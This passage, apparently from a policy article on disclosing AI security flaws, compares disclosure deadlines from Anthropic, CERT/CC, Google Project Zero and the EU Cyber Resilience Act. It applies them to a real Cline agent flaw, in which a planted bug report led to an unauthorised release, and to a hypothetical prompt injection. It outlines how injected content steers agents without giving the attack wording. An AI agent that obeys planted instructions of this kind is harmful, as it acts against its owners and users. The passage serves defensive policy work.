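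Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's bounty programme, and the two companies disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules. Anthropic said Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems and had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice by accessing as little data as possible. Both could be partly right, since a researcher can access very little data and still fail to report every step.

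Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though he considered the risk common and difficult. His view supports Cathedral on how serious the finding was, but only a full record of the agents' activity could settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

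Both companies also had reasons to present the episode in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was less than a month from selling its shares to the public.

### Legal duties and proposals

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The law also makes some reporting compulsory from September 2026, 21 months after it took effect.

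Since then, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, although the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

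The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's private report or conference talk does not trigger it, so the law puts no pressure on a vendor until an attack is known. The duty may also not apply to prompt injections, because they can succeed without leaving a trace. The law covers online services that a product needs in order to work, but it may not cover an agent that exists only as a website.

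National laws can also affect what researchers dare to publish. HackerOne lists a 2016 French law that protects people who report flaws in good faith only if they report exclusively to the state's cybersecurity agency. A researcher who also warned the public would apparently lose that protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The first is a standard report form, with agreed rules of conduct for researchers. The second is that AI companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who report them in good faith. The third is a shared system for passing reports to every company that a flaw may affect.

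The first two proposals would reduce refusals and disputes like Cathedral's. The third covers attacks that work on several companies' models, which a single vendor's bounty does not. But a body that collected such attacks would hold many working exploits, so Project Zero's worry about leaks would apply especially to it.

### Two flaws under each rule

The table applies these rules to two flaws. The first is the flaw at Cline that Adnan Khan reported on 1 January 2026. Cline fixed it only after Khan published on 9 February. The second is a hypothetical injection, also reported on 1 January, that works 40% of the time. Retraining can make it succeed less often but can't eliminate it. The table's dates assume that neither vendor releases a fix before the deadline.

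| Rule | Cline's flaw | The injection |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | About 8 January: the product's name and the deadline | About 8 January: the product's name and the deadline |
| Anthropic's 30 days for serious flaws | 31 January: the report | 31 January: the report |
| CERT/CC's 45 days | 15 February: a description without exploit code | 15 February: a description without exploit code |
| Google Project Zero's 90 days | 1 April: full details, usually with a proof of concept | 1 April, or as soon as the vendor refuses to fix it: full details, probably with the wording |
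| OpenAI's terms for its own products | No set date | No set date, and too unreliable for the safety bounty |
| Closed contest | The result, once the organisers announce it | The result and perhaps the success rate |

At Cline, an attacker planted a bug report on 28 January. By then, only the early notice rule would have made anything public. The unauthorised release followed on 17 February. A 30-day deadline would have given Cline 17 days to react before that release, and a 45-day deadline only two. A 90-day deadline would have expired six weeks after the release. If Khan had treated the release failures of 31 January to 3 February as attacks and applied Project Zero's seven-day rule, publication would have come between 7 and 10 February, about when it actually did.

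Privately bringing in an outside coordinator might have helped more than any of these dates. Under its new policy, Anthropic will aim to do this if a maintainer has not responded after 15 days. For Cline, that would have been 16 January, 12 days before the planted bug report. Once Cline looked at the problem, it removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour, so the delay came from nobody reading the private report rather than from the engineering work.

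For the injection, how much the researcher publishes matters more than when, because the vendor cannot completely fix the flaw by any deadline. An early notice would give owners too little information to protect themselves, while full details would give attackers wording that might also work on other agents. A description like CERT/CC's is the most useful of these options if it includes what the agent did, what kind of content carried the instruction and which permissions allowed the harm. Owners could then restrict the agent, and the researcher could send the wording privately to the vendors whose products it affects.
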